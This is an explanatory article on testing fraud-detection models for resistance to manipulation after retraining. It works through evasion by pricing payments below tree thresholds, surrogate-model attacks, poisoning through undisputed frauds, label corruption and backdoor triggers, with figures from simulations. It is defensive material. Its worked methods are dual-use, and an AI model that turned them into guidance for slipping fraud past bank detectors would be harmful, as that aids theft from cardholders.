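# Adversarial robustness testing of fraud-detection models after major retraining

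## What does a fraud-detection model do, and why is it retrained?

A fraud-detection model is a statistical model that gives each payment or application a fraud score, an estimate of the probability that it is fraudulent. A bank or payment firm compares the score with a threshold and lets the payment pass, sends it to a human reviewer or blocks it. Because customers and fraudsters change their habits, firms retrain these models on newer data and occasionally rebuild one on a substantially different dataset. Adversarial robustness testing means attacking the model with deliberately altered transactions to find out how easily a fraudster could get past it.

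Worldwide losses from payment fraud were $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023). In Europe, they were about €4.2 billion in 2024, according to European Central Bank (ECB) data cited in *AI-enabled fraud* (2026), by the Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL).

The ECB also collects data on AI use at the large banks it supervises. More than 85% of them use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), but that share includes uses such as contract review and customer support. The ECB also held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for fraud detection. According to ECB Banking Supervision (2025), those ten made up about 26% of all large banks that reported having such a system in production, which implies a total of roughly 38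 banks. The ECB's data collection for 2024 covered 110 banks, so if the 38 belong to that round, about a third of large supervised banks used AI for fraud detection. The same calculation gives only about 15 banks for credit scoring.

### From a card payment to a decision

Suppose a fraudster uses stolen card details to buy a €180 pair of headphones from an online shop at 23:40, on a phone the cardholder has never used. The bank receives the payment as a few raw fields: the amount, the time, and identifiers for the payee and the device. These fields reveal little on their own, since many honest people buy headphones late at night.

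The bank's software therefore looks up the account's history and computes aggregated features, which combine several transactions into a measure of the customer's habits. Over the past week, the real cardholder made six payments totalling €150, an average of €25, so the new payment is 7.2 times the usual size. The account has never paid this shop or used this device before. Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraud detection usually relies on aggregated features like these. They limit an attacker, who can choose the amount of the new payment but cannot change the cardholder's past spending.

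Text and yes/no fields become numbers too, so the whole payment becomes a list of numbers, which the model turns into a score between 0 and 1. The bank treats the payment as suspicious if the score exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) reports that this threshold is typically far below 0.5, because a model trained overwhelmingly on legitimate payments tends to give very low scores to everything. Firms tune the threshold to their business needs, since missed frauds and refused sales both cost money. In the example, the bank reviews any payment that scores above 0.05 and blocks any that scores above 0.30. The headphones payment scores 0.08, so a member of staff checks it before it goes through.

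*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks in the ECB's workshop sample mainly used models based on decision trees for both credit scoring and fraud detection. Where they used neural networks, it was mainly for fraud detection. Cartella and colleagues likewise describe boosted trees as a common choice for tables of data in which one class is rare. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the features, ending in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds the trees' numbers to get a total, F, and converts it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

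For the headphones, F is about −2.44, which gives the score of 0.08. Suppose only one tree depends on the size of the payment, and it adds 0.9 more to F when the payment exceeds five times the weekly average. Cutting the price from €180 to €130 doesn't change the score, because €130 is still 5.2 times the average. At €122 the ratio is below five, so F falls to −3.34 and the score to about 0.034, and the payment passes without review. A boosted-tree model has many such steps, where the score stays constant over a wide range of inputs and then drops suddenly. Some attack methods, which researchers developed largely for neural networks, follow the slope of a model's output. Where the output is constant, the slope doesn't indicate which way to change the input, so testers of tree models need methods that work without a slope.

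### Rare frauds and late labels

Frauds often make up well under 1% of the records. That makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, close to useless. Take 100,000 payments of which 200 are fraudulent, and compare a rule that passes everything with one model at two thresholds:

| Decision rule | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
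| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | undefined | 0% |
| Model, low threshold | 500 | 150 | 99.60% | 30% | 75% |
| Model, high threshold | 120 | 90 | 99.86% | 75% | 45% |

The rule that catches no fraud is more accurate than the model that catches three quarters of it. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. The share of legitimate payments flagged by mistake is nearly as misleading as accuracy here. At the low threshold it is 350 out of 99,800, or about 0.35%, although 70% of alerts are false.

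Precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions as the threshold changes, so analysts also want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, called the PR-AUC. They commonly compute it by going down the list of payments from the highest score to the lowest, recording the precision at each fraud, and averaging those values. If a list of ten payments has two frauds, ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4 and the PR-AUC is 0.75. The PR-AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of frauds in the data for a random one, which is 0.002 in the table above.

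After retraining, a model's PR-AUC can rise even if the model separates fraud from legitimate payments no better than before. For example, if the new dataset contains 1% fraud instead of 0.2%, the random baseline is five times higher. Two models' PR-AUC values are comparable only when both are measured on the same records.

All these measures require knowing which payments were fraudulent, but this information, called the label, often arrives late. A cardholder may not notice a strange payment until the monthly statement, and the bank may then need weeks to settle the dispute. A firm therefore cannot assume that last week's undisputed payments were legitimate. Training on them immediately will teach the model to treat some frauds as legitimate, but waiting three months means training on fraud patterns that may be out of date.

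Blocked payments leave a different gap in the data. A stopped payment leads to no dispute, so unless the cardholder confirms or denies having made it, nobody finds out whether the block was right. Counting every blocked payment as fraud copies the old model's mistakes into the new model's training data, while leaving them all out removes the cases the old model scored highest. The bank can close some of the gap by letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through and waiting for the outcome, but it loses money on the fraudulent ones. The old model thus shapes the data the next one learns from. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider form of this feedback in financial systems, where model outputs return as later inputs.

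Scarce labels also limit adversarial tests. Cartella and colleagues started their simulated attacks only from real frauds that the model already caught, since a payment that would pass anyway doesn't need disguising. In the table's low-threshold case, the same rule leaves 150 usable records out of 100,000.

### Routine refresh and major retraining

Fraud-detection models are usually retrained because of concept drift, a change over time in the patterns the model has to recognise. Cartella and colleagues use the term for fraudsters' constant invention of new methods, and Lunghi and colleagues apply it to customers' changing habits. A model trained on two-year-old transactions will raise false alarms about today's customers and miss today's frauds.

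Some systems adapt continuously, but none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops lets a fraud-detection or credit-scoring model keep learning by itself once it is in service, because they want models to stay stable and auditable. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. Where banks do prohibit continuous learning, a changed model has to be introduced as a new version, which staff can test before it replaces the old one.

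The amount of testing needed depends on what changed. In a routine refresh, the firm adds the latest months of data and keeps the same features, customer base and type of model. In a major retraining, it rebuilds the model on a substantially new dataset. The difference is one of degree, but a few events regularly lead to a major retraining.

Behaviour may change too quickly for a refresh to handle, as when a large share of a bank's customers switches from shops to online purchases within weeks. Entering a new country brings different normal amounts, payment hours and payees, and a new product such as instant transfers brings types of fraud that do not appear in the card data. A change of data supplier is easier to overlook. If a bank starts buying device information from a new vendor, a column called "device risk" may keep its name while its numbers mean something else. After a merger, two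 institutions have to combine records that they labelled under different rules. For example, only one of them may have counted cases where a customer was tricked into sending money as fraud.

A firm may also want a different type of model, such as a neural network instead of boosted trees. It will often change the data at the same time, since either change requires a full rebuild and a new approval. If a tester then finds the new version easier to evade, they cannot immediately tell which change is responsible.

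### Attacks, and the tests that imitate them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model decide wrongly. The €122 headphone purchase is one if the fraudster chose the cheaper pair to stay below the threshold. In the notation of Cartella and colleagues, the attacker starts from a fraudulent transaction t that the model M classifies as fraud, M(t) = 1, and looks for a change p such that M(t + p) = 0. Using such altered transactions against an already trained model is called an evasion attack.

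A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker places misleading records in the training data so that the next model learns the wrong patterns. Every retraining gives the attacker another chance to do this. Lunghi and colleagues distinguish evasion and poisoning from attempts to extract private information about the training data, and from attacks that cause so many false alarms that the system becomes unusable. Robustness testing after retraining deals mainly with the first two.

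Attackers differ in what they know, and a test has to assume some level of knowledge:

- With full knowledge (a white-box attack), the attacker has the model itself. In the example, that means being able to read off the rule about five times the weekly average and price the purchase accordingly.
- With partial knowledge (grey-box), the attacker has some of the pieces, such as part of the training data or a list of the features. Cartella and colleagues assumed an attacker who holds the training data but does not know the design of the real model. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and prepare the attack on that.
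- With no inside knowledge (black-box), the attacker can only submit payments and watch what happens. Lunghi and colleagues sketch a crude version, in which fraudsters compromise a batch of cards and sacrifice some of them to learn which transactions go through.

The amount of knowledge a test assumes the attacker has can change the result a great deal. Cartella and colleagues found a successful disguise for every fraud they attacked in their experimental setting, but when they submitted their altered transactions to a production system, 13.6% succeeded. A test that assumes full knowledge shows the worst case, while one that assumes none is closer to an outsider's position, so neither result can replace the other.

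An ordinary performance test takes labelled payments that the model has not seen in training, preferably from a later period, scores them exactly as they occurred and computes precision, recall and PR-AUC. These metrics measure average performance on past behaviour. An adversarial test takes the frauds that the model catches and searches for an altered version of each that would pass. Its result depends on how well the tester searched, so a failed attack shows only that the tester found no such version with that method and that amount of effort.

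The search can also go wrong for technical reasons. Cartella and colleagues began with a standard software library for adversarial attacks, written mostly for images, which counted an attack as successful once the fraud score fell below 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.05 would block a transaction scoring 0.40, but the library would have counted it as a successful attack. Their results were poor until they gave the attack algorithms the real threshold.

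A retrained model can do better than the old one on an ordinary test and worse on an adversarial test. Suppose the old model catches 150 of 200 frauds, and a tester can disguise 60 of those 150 so that the model misses them. Its recall is 75% on the payments as they occurred, which is all an ordinary test measures, and 45% once the fraudster adapts. The retrained model catches 160 of the 200, which raises its recall on the original payments to 80%. But the same tester, with the same method and effort, can disguise 96 of those 160, which leaves 64 caught and a recall under attack of 32%.

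## Why can retraining on new data weaken resistance to manipulation?

Retraining adjusts a fraud-detection model to fit the labels of past payments as closely as possible. It does not account for how much a fraudster would have to change a payment to get it through, so a retrained model can fit the new data better than its predecessor and still be easier to evade.

Retraining can weaken resistance to manipulation in four ways. It moves the boundary between payments the model accepts and those it rejects. It can make the model depend more on features that fraudsters control. The new data may contain very few examples of some kinds of payment. If the firm previously trained the model to resist attacks, further training without attacks can undo that resistance.

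### The decision boundary moves

A model's decision boundary consists of the inputs that score exactly at the threshold. The bank lets payments on one side pass and reviews or blocks those on the other. To evade the model, a fraudster has to move a payment across the boundary by changing only the features they control.

In the headphones example, the fraudster got through by spending just under €125, because one of the model's trees splits at that amount, five times the customer's weekly average. Suppose the bank retrains the model after a holiday season in which many honest customers made one large purchase. Splitting at six times the average then fits the data better because it causes fewer false alarms. The fraudster can now spend just under €150 of the original €180, instead of just under €125.

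Small shifts like this happen even when customers' behaviour stays the same, because every training set is a sample of the payments that could have occurred. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examines the effect on chemistry data, where some predictions flip when researchers retrain a model on another random sample of the same dataset. Comparing just two such models identified the predictions that would flip better than the uncertainty in a single model's output did. A payment near the boundary can therefore pass after retraining even if neither the customer nor the fraudster has changed their behaviour. The chemistry results don't show how often this happens with boosted trees.

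### The model relies more on features fraudsters can change

Suppose a model uses two features, each between 0 and 1: *a* measures how unusual the amount is, and *d* how unfamiliar the device is. The bank stops payments that score above 0.5. The old and the retrained model weight the features differently:

Old score = 0.2a + 0.8d

New score = 0.7a + 0.3d

A fraudster plans a purchase with a = 0.9 and d = 0.7. Choosing something cheaper lowers a to 0.3, but the fraudster can't change d without the cardholder's phone. The old model's score falls from 0.74 to 0.62, which is still high enough for the bank to stop the payment. With the new model, the score falls from 0.84 to 0.42, and the payment goes through.

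The new model scored the unaltered payment higher than the old one did and so seemed to be the better detector, but 0.63 of its 0.84 came from the amount, which the fraudster controls. The old model would have stopped the payment whatever the amount, because the device alone contributes 0.56, while the new model lets it through once a falls below about 0.41.

A shift like this can happen even when the data is accurate. For example, if the bank has recently moved its customers to a new app, honest customers' phones may look unfamiliar for months. An unfamiliar device is then a poor sign of fraud, so training gives more weight to the transaction amount. Past frauds were large because the old model gave fraudsters little reason to keep them small, but they will have a reason once the new model is in service.

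Some features are also more expensive for fraudsters to change than others. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with a large online payment company and report in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* that an account about six months old cost fraudsters around $42, compared with $21 for a new one. A model that relies on account age therefore makes fraud more expensive. If retraining shifts weight from account age to transfer amount, fraudsters can avoid that expense.

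Research on images offers some evidence that training for accuracy can increase a model's reliance on easily altered features. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a neural network trained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. They used seven methods to produce 231 models, which they attacked repeatedly during training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy quickly reached about 90%. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% early on, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

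Li and colleagues attribute the fall to features that predict the category well but are easy to disturb. They illustrate this with a simple model that adds up 100 weak, independent signals. The sum is right 99% of the time if each signal differs from zero by only about 0.23 standard deviations on average. An attacker who can move every signal by about half a standard deviation reverses the result. The experiments didn't isolate such features in the image models, so this explanation of the decline isn't based on direct observation.

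Robustness declined more steeply when the new task differed more from the original training data. It stayed relatively stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose ten categories all appear in the original data. If fraud-detection models behave the same way, a major retraining carries more risk than a routine refresh.

The same experiments suggest that testing a model on unfamiliar data is a poor substitute for attacking it. Li and colleagues also tested models on a kind of picture not used in fine-tuning, such as sketches instead of photographs. Performance on these pictures closely tracked ordinary accuracy, whereas performance under attack fell steeply. A fraud-detection model could likewise do well on next month's payments, or on payments from another country, while becoming easier to evade.

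### The new data leave gaps

Tan and colleagues explain evasion mainly by a lack of data. In their account, fraudsters succeed by altering transactions until they no longer resemble any in the training data. The model still scores these transactions, but there are no labelled examples to check the scores against.

To estimate how large such areas can be, they imagine a cube around each training record. The side of the cube, ε, depends on the distance to the nearest point where either the model's decision or the true label changes. With N records, d features and a total volume Vol of possible inputs, the share of the space that the data cover, γ, has an upper limit:

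γ ≤ N · (ε / Vol^(1/d))^d

The expression in brackets is the ratio of one cube's side to the side of the whole space. Raising it to the power d gives the share of the space that one record covers, and multiplying by N gives the total for all the records. The true coverage is lower if the cubes overlap.

If each record covers a cube spanning a tenth of the range of every feature, a million records could just fill a space with six features, since 1,000,000 × 0.1^6 = 1. They could cover at most 1% of a space with eight features, and at most 0.01% with ten.

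A major retraining can change every quantity this limit depends on. A new data supplier adds columns, which raises d. Dropping one bank's records after a merger lowers N, and a new product with a higher payment limit increases Vol. In each case, the retrained model may have less supporting data than the old one in places a fraudster can reach.

The formula is an imperfect description of real payments. Features such as income, spending and location are correlated, so payments cluster, and most of the empty space corresponds to payments that nobody could make. The formula also holds ε fixed as the number of features changes. Finally, a model can classify payments correctly even in regions where it has no data.

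Tan and colleagues tested the idea by attacking models trained on three fraud datasets with 11, 30 and 173 features. The model with 11 features resisted the attacks best as the attack budget increased. The datasets also differ in origin and in the kinds of features, so the number of features may not be the only reason.

How a model behaves in a gap in its training data depends on the type of model. Boosted trees can't continue a trend, as *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes in a study of hard-disk failures. Beyond the range of the training data, the model returns the value of the nearest leaf, the end point of a tree. If the largest payment in the new dataset was €2,000, raising a transfer from €2,000 to €9,000 doesn't change how much the amount contributes to the fraud score.

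Categories can cause a similar problem, which the hard-disk study describes for LightGBM, a common program for building boosted trees. When a tree splits on a category, LightGBM sends certain categories down one branch and all others, including any missing from the training data, down the other. A payment type introduced after retraining would therefore receive a score based on those other categories, and that score might be low.

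A firm can also create gaps by discarding old records. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in malware detectors. Malware makers, like fraudsters, change their methods to avoid detection. Each update added three months of data. The researchers first tested a neural network on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. When they trained it further on only the newest apps at each update, an average of 3.17% of the malware samples went from caught to missed. When each update also included all the earlier apps, the average was 1.16%. On a second, larger dataset, the figures were 2.92% and 0.54%.

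Ghiani and colleagues did not alter the malware, so these figures show old threats becoming effective again without any new effort by an attacker. The equivalent in banking would be a fraud method that the bank stopped two years ago but that works again because the retrained model has seen few examples of it. Keeping all the old data also causes problems, since it preserves outdated customer habits.

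Training on recent data doesn't by itself prevent evasion. In an experiment using a company's real payments, Tan and colleagues trained models on transactions from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on the following two months. Attacks on the company increased sharply in January 2023 and doubled its loss rate that month. Its risk-control staff concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the deployed detection system and altered their transactions to exploit them. In the experiment, a conventionally trained model also became much worse at identifying fraud, although its training data had ended only five weeks before the attacks intensified. Tan and colleagues did not compare it with an older model, so their results don't show whether retraining had weakened its resistance.

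### Training continues without attacks

Some developers use adversarial training to make a model more resistant to manipulation. They alter records to make the model misclassify them, then train it on the altered records with the correct labels. Later training can undo this resistance.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, observed this loss of resistance in CIFAR-10 image classifiers that earlier researchers had built to withstand attacks. They continued training the classifiers on unaltered photographs, using a method meant to preserve the correct decisions of the model being replaced. In the most extreme case, the error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, but a test using only unaltered photographs would have shown an improvement, with the error falling from 12.89% to 5.35%.

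Across ten such updates, ordinary error fell by an average of 4.62 percentage points, while error under attack rose by an average of 15.14. When Angioni and colleagues included attacked photographs in the same kind of training, error under attack rose by an average of 4.38 points. This increase also depended on the starting model. Without attacked photographs in the training, it was 15 to 43 points for one model but only 4 to 6 points for another.

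Training a model against a new attack can also weaken its resistance to earlier ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) first trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that change the colour values of pixels. They then fine-tuned it solely on attacks that shift pixels slightly, and its accuracy under the original attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. After they trained it on a third type of attack, its accuracy under the pixel-shifting attacks fell from 54.5% to 11.17%.

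A fraud team could run into the same problem if it trained a model to recognise frauds with reduced amounts and later updated it using only frauds with faked devices. The image experiments involve neural networks, whose training can continue from where it stopped. But a team that rebuilds a boosted-tree model from scratch keeps none of the old trees, so any resistance has to come from the new training data. If the team leaves the attacked records out of that data, the retrained model can't learn from them.

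### Counting what an update breaks

Average results can hide these losses. Ghiani and colleagues give an example of two updates that leave a detector with the same accuracy. In the first, 10% of samples are ones that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In the second, that share is 30%, but the new version also corrects more of the old version's errors.

A case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong is called a negative flip. Angioni and colleagues extend the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is a case on which no successful attack was found against the old model but one is found against the new model. The two rates are:

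NF = (1/m) · Σⱼ I[old(xⱼ) = yⱼ and new(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ]

RNF = (1/m) · Σⱼ I[old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ]

Here m is the number of test records, xⱼ is a record and yⱼ is its true label. I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each formula gives the share of records that flipped. The tester alters xⱼ to produce x′ⱼ against the old model and x″ⱼ against the new one. Both must stay within the perturbation budget, the test's limit on how far an attacker may change a record.

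Scoring four frauds with the two invented models from earlier shows how the measures differ. The bank stops any payment that scores above 0.5.

| Fraud and alteration | Old score, before → after | New score, before → after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: d = 0.7; a cut from 0.9 to 0.3 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.42 | Robustness negative flip |
| B: d = 0.3; a cut from 0.9 to 0.3 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.72 → 0.30 | New model catches the original, but both miss the altered version |
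| C: d = 0.8; a cut from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.31 | Negative flip and robustness negative flip |
| D: a = 0.8; d cut from 0.7 to 0.1 | 0.72 → 0.24 | 0.77 → 0.59 | New model resists an attack that the old one did not |

An ordinary test would show that the new model now catches B but misses C, and would show no change for A and D. Fraud C counts under both formulas because the new model misses it even when it is unaltered. Cases that count under both were very rare in the experiments of Angioni and colleagues.

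Testers have to search for attacks on each model separately, because two models can have different weak points. Suppose a tester gets past the old model by pricing the headphones at €122, just below five times the weekly average. If retraining has moved that split to four times the average, the new model stops the €122 payment, and a tester who only reused the old attack would wrongly conclude that the weakness was gone. A tester who searched again would find that €98 works, so a fraudster can still get through if the budget allows that price.

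The search also has to be equally thorough for both models. The formula counts a flip when no altered version within the budget gets past the old model but at least one gets past the new model. A weak search against the old model makes it look more robust than it is and inflates the number of flips, while flips are missed if the search against the new model is weak.

Angioni and colleagues applied the measure to seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. They treated each as the old model and each of the others as its replacement, and attacked every model separately on the same 2,000 test photographs. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3%, of its range. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the photographs were robustness negative flips.

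In one pair of old and replacement models, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but the flip rate was 6.30%. The replacement became vulnerable to attacks on 126 photographs that the old model had resisted, and became resistant on 144 others, a net gain of only 18. In another pair, the error rate fell much further, from 44.15% to 36.70%, but the replacement still became vulnerable on 65 photographs.

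The same accounting applies to fraud-detection models, since an average can improve despite individual losses whenever gains outnumber them. The 2% to 6% rate does not transfer to them, because Angioni and colleagues replaced one published image model with another rather than retraining one on newer data. Their attacks could also change every pixel slightly, while a fraudster typically changes a few features by large amounts. None of the sources consulted measures robustness negative flips on fraud data, or changes in individual decisions between an old and a retrained boosted-tree model.

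A test on fraud data would also need to measure flipped frauds as a share of all frauds, not of all payments. If ten of 200 frauds flip in a test set of 100,000 payments, the rate is 5% of the frauds but 0.01% of all payments. Ghiani and colleagues avoid this problem by counting flips separately for malicious and harmless apps.

### When new data close old gaps

Retraining can also make a model harder to evade. Fraud D in the table got past the old model because the fraudster made the device look familiar. The new model stops it because it gives more weight to the amount. This change helps against a fraudster who can fake a device but insists on a large purchase, though it makes evasion easier for one who can't fake a device but can choose a smaller purchase.

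New data help most directly when they include correctly labeled examples of the attack. Dai and colleagues' network correctly classified only 2.08% of photographs with shifted pixels before it had trained on any, and 54.5% after fine-tuning on that attack. For a bank, the equivalent would be a dataset with many confirmed frauds of a kind the old model missed.

Retraining on altered frauds helps more when they still differ from honest payments. Tan and colleagues give an invented example in which a model has one feature and misses 20.71% of frauds. After the fraudsters alter that feature, it misses 37.59%. Retraining on the altered frauds moves the best threshold only slightly, from 0 to about −0.03, and the model still misses 36.82% of them. False alarms rise from 20.71% to 21.48% of honest payments. The two groups now overlap so much that no threshold separates them well, so the bank would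 need another feature that the fraudsters haven't changed.

The labels also have to arrive in time. If the bank retrains before customers dispute the frauds that the old model missed, the new model learns to treat such payments as safe.

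## Can fraudsters corrupt the data a model is retrained on?

Fraudsters can corrupt a model's training data without access to the bank's database, by committing a fraud that the current model passes. Unless someone disputes the payment, the bank records it as legitimate and trains the next model on it. A successful evasion attack on a periodically retrained model is therefore also a poisoning attack, as Biarese notes in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from Milan (2022–23).

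### How a missed fraud helps the next one

In the headphones example, the fraudster got through by spending €122, just under five times the cardholder's average payment. The account now has seven payments totalling €272. The average has risen from €25 to about €39 and the limit from €125 to about €194, so the fraudster can return the next day and buy the €180 pair. By then, the shop and the phone are no longer new to the account.

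Before the bank retrains the model, the missed fraud changes only the history used to compute this customer's features. Retraining can extend the effect to other customers.

Suppose the new model groups together payments of four to six times the customer's average made from unfamiliar devices, and scores them all by the share of known frauds in the group. With 200 such payments in the training data, including 12 confirmed frauds, the score would be 0.06, above the bank's review threshold of 0.05. But the data also contain 60 more payments, made by fraudsters at just under five times the average, which the old model passed. Nobody has disputed them, so they count as legitimate and lower the score to 12 in 260, or 0.046. The new model therefore passes the whole group, including payments of nearly six times the average that the old model would have sent for review. The true share of fraud in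 the group is 72 in 260, or 28%.

### A simulated attack on bank transfers

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this loop with two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker had 588,211 transfers from December 2012 to September 2013. The bank's models used 475,767 from October 2014 to February 2015. Both totals include synthetic frauds, which the researchers added because the bank's data held few real ones. Fraud made up 0.73% of the attacker's set and 1.02% of the bank's.

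The researchers attacked six detection systems, including boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many separately trained trees. In each simulation, the attacker chose 30 victims, whose past transfers they could observe through malware, and repeated three steps:

1. They studied how much each victim usually sent, how often and at what times.
2. They drafted transfers that imitated those habits and ran them through a surrogate model. If the surrogate flagged a transfer, they lowered the amount and tried again, or gave up once the amount was too small to be worthwhile.
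3. They submitted the remaining transfers to the bank. If the bank's model flagged any of them, the bank froze the account and the attack on that victim ended.

The bank treated every transfer that passed as legitimate and retrained its model after one or two weeks, depending on the schedule. The attacker then made more fraudulent transfers. A greedy attacker could raise the amounts by 175%, up to €5,000, and a conservative one by 75%, up to €2,500. A medium strategy fell between the two. The attack lasted two months.

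The researchers also varied what the attacker knew. An attacker with partial knowledge knew the model's features and retraining schedule, but not its training data or type. An attacker with no knowledge had only their own dataset and some of the victims' past transfers. The table shows the results with retraining every two weeks. Each amount is an average of three simulations, and the ranges cover the three strategies.

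| Attacker's knowledge | Victims protected | Stolen, all six systems | Stolen, boosted trees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–91% | €41,995–349,876 | €146,790–264,530 |
| Partial | 53–90% | €50,892–388,342 | €117,235–190,480 |
| Full | 0% | €213,026–1,029,231 | €362,870–468,046 |

In their summary, Paladini and colleagues report a detection rate of 55% to 91% against attackers with partial or no knowledge. This rate is the share of victims for whom the model flagged at least one fraud, not the share of frauds it caught. The random forest eventually flagged fraud against 91% of the victims of a greedy attacker with no knowledge, but the attacker still stole €65,107. About half of the attacker's frauds got through, and the median time to detection was about ten days.

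Knowing the model's features did not consistently help the attacker. The models also flagged an unusually high share of legitimate transfers, between 4% and 9%. A bank that can't tolerate so many false alarms would have to use a higher threshold, which would probably make evasion easier.

How much of the damage came from retraining is less clear. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the undetected frauds made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers, or about 55 to 114 transfers. The amount stolen still grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. Part of that growth must come from the attacker's plan to take more each time, and part may come from the victims' altered histories. Paladini and colleagues report no attack on a model that the bank left unchanged, a comparison that would have separated these effects from poisoning.

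To keep up with customers' changing habits, the simulated bank gave recent transfers more weight. A transfer from six months earlier counted about 37% as much as a new one. This may have helped the attacker, because new poisoned records had more influence than old legitimate ones.

The simulation also assumes that victims never complain. The largest theft with partial knowledge was about €12,900 per victim, which many customers would notice within two months. The assumption is more realistic for small thefts and for accounts that owners seldom check. The attacker also benefited from both datasets coming from the same bank, because the surrogate learned from customers much like the victims.

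### Does faster retraining help the bank or the attacker?

Frequent retraining exposes a model to new kinds of fraud sooner, but it does not necessarily protect a bank better. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks, with one main exception. An attacker with full knowledge of the neural network stole between €728,843 and €913,697 under weekly retraining, almost double the amount under the two-week schedule.

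In an earlier master's thesis from Milan, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), Ventura found a much larger effect. Ventura simulated attacks on 15 victims and eight types of model, with an attacker who could also choose details such as the internet address and the receiving account. With full knowledge of a random forest, the attacker stole €8.73 million from domestic victims when the model was retrained weekly and €2.07 million when it was retrained every two weeks. Across all eight models, weekly retraining increased thefts from domestic victims roughly four- to sixfold.

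Ventura attributes the increase to faster poisoning. The attacker attempts larger frauds after each retraining, so eight weeks allow about eight rounds on a weekly schedule but only about four on the slower one. If each round brings in 40% more than the one before, eight rounds yield nearly five times as much in total as four.

Results were mixed when the attacker had partial or no knowledge. Against boosted trees, for example, an attacker with no knowledge stole €1.02 million from domestic victims under weekly retraining and €1.21 million under the slower schedule. The sums are implausible, since €8.73 million is more than €580,000 per victim in two months, even spread over all 15 victims. The comparison between schedules is more informative, although it comes from a thesis with few victims.

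Faster retraining sometimes helped a fully informed attacker and did not consistently protect the bank against this attack. Both simulations added recent payments to the training data without waiting to see whether customers disputed them, so they don't show what happens when a bank retrains often but waits for reliable labels.

### False labels, tainted data and backdoors

In the loop, the bank itself assigns the wrong labels in good faith. Someone who can edit the training data, or who supplies part of it, can corrupt it in other ways.

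The simplest way to corrupt the data is to change labels, for example by marking known frauds as legitimate. A dishonest employee could do this, or an intruder at a data supplier. In an experiment with insurance claims, poisoned training data reduced the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, according to *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025).

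An ordinary test would reveal a drop that large, as long as the test records are labeled correctly. If the bank takes its training and test records from the same corrupted source, the model's mistakes may match the false labels and be scored as correct.

Attackers can also use a clean-label attack, in which they alter a record's other fields but leave its label unchanged. *SAGE* (2026) explains that these attacks pass inspections that would expose a changed label, because each record remains consistent with its label.

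Fraudsters could corrupt outside datasets because the buyer has little control over how the supplier collects them. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large dataset compiled from the web by buying expired domains that it indexed. Banks don't usually train fraud-detection models on web pages, but they may buy device scores or shared fraud reports whose origins are just as hard to check.

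A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned data. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual combination of amount, payment hour and type of shop, and adds records that contain it and carry the label "legitimate". If T(x) is payment x with the trigger added, the attacker wants a model that satisfies two conditions:

poisoned(x) ≈ clean(x) for ordinary payments

poisoned(T(x)) = legitimate for any payment x

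The first condition hides the backdoor, because ordinary test records don't contain the trigger and so precision, recall and PR-AUC barely change. The second lets the attacker get any fraud past the model by adding the trigger.

Backdoors can work on the kinds of models that banks use. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested a backdoor attack on five datasets and four types of model, including boosted trees. The attack's success rate was as high as 100%, and the poisoned records got past common outlier checks. However, the attacker had full access to the training data, which a fraudster who can only submit payments does not have.

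In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoor attacks on boosted trees and neural networks using two insurance datasets, one of health insurance claims and one of 15,420 vehicle insurance cases, 923 of them fraudulent. The attacks, which sometimes needed only a few added records, worked well on models trained on one dataset and poorly on those trained on the other, so success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

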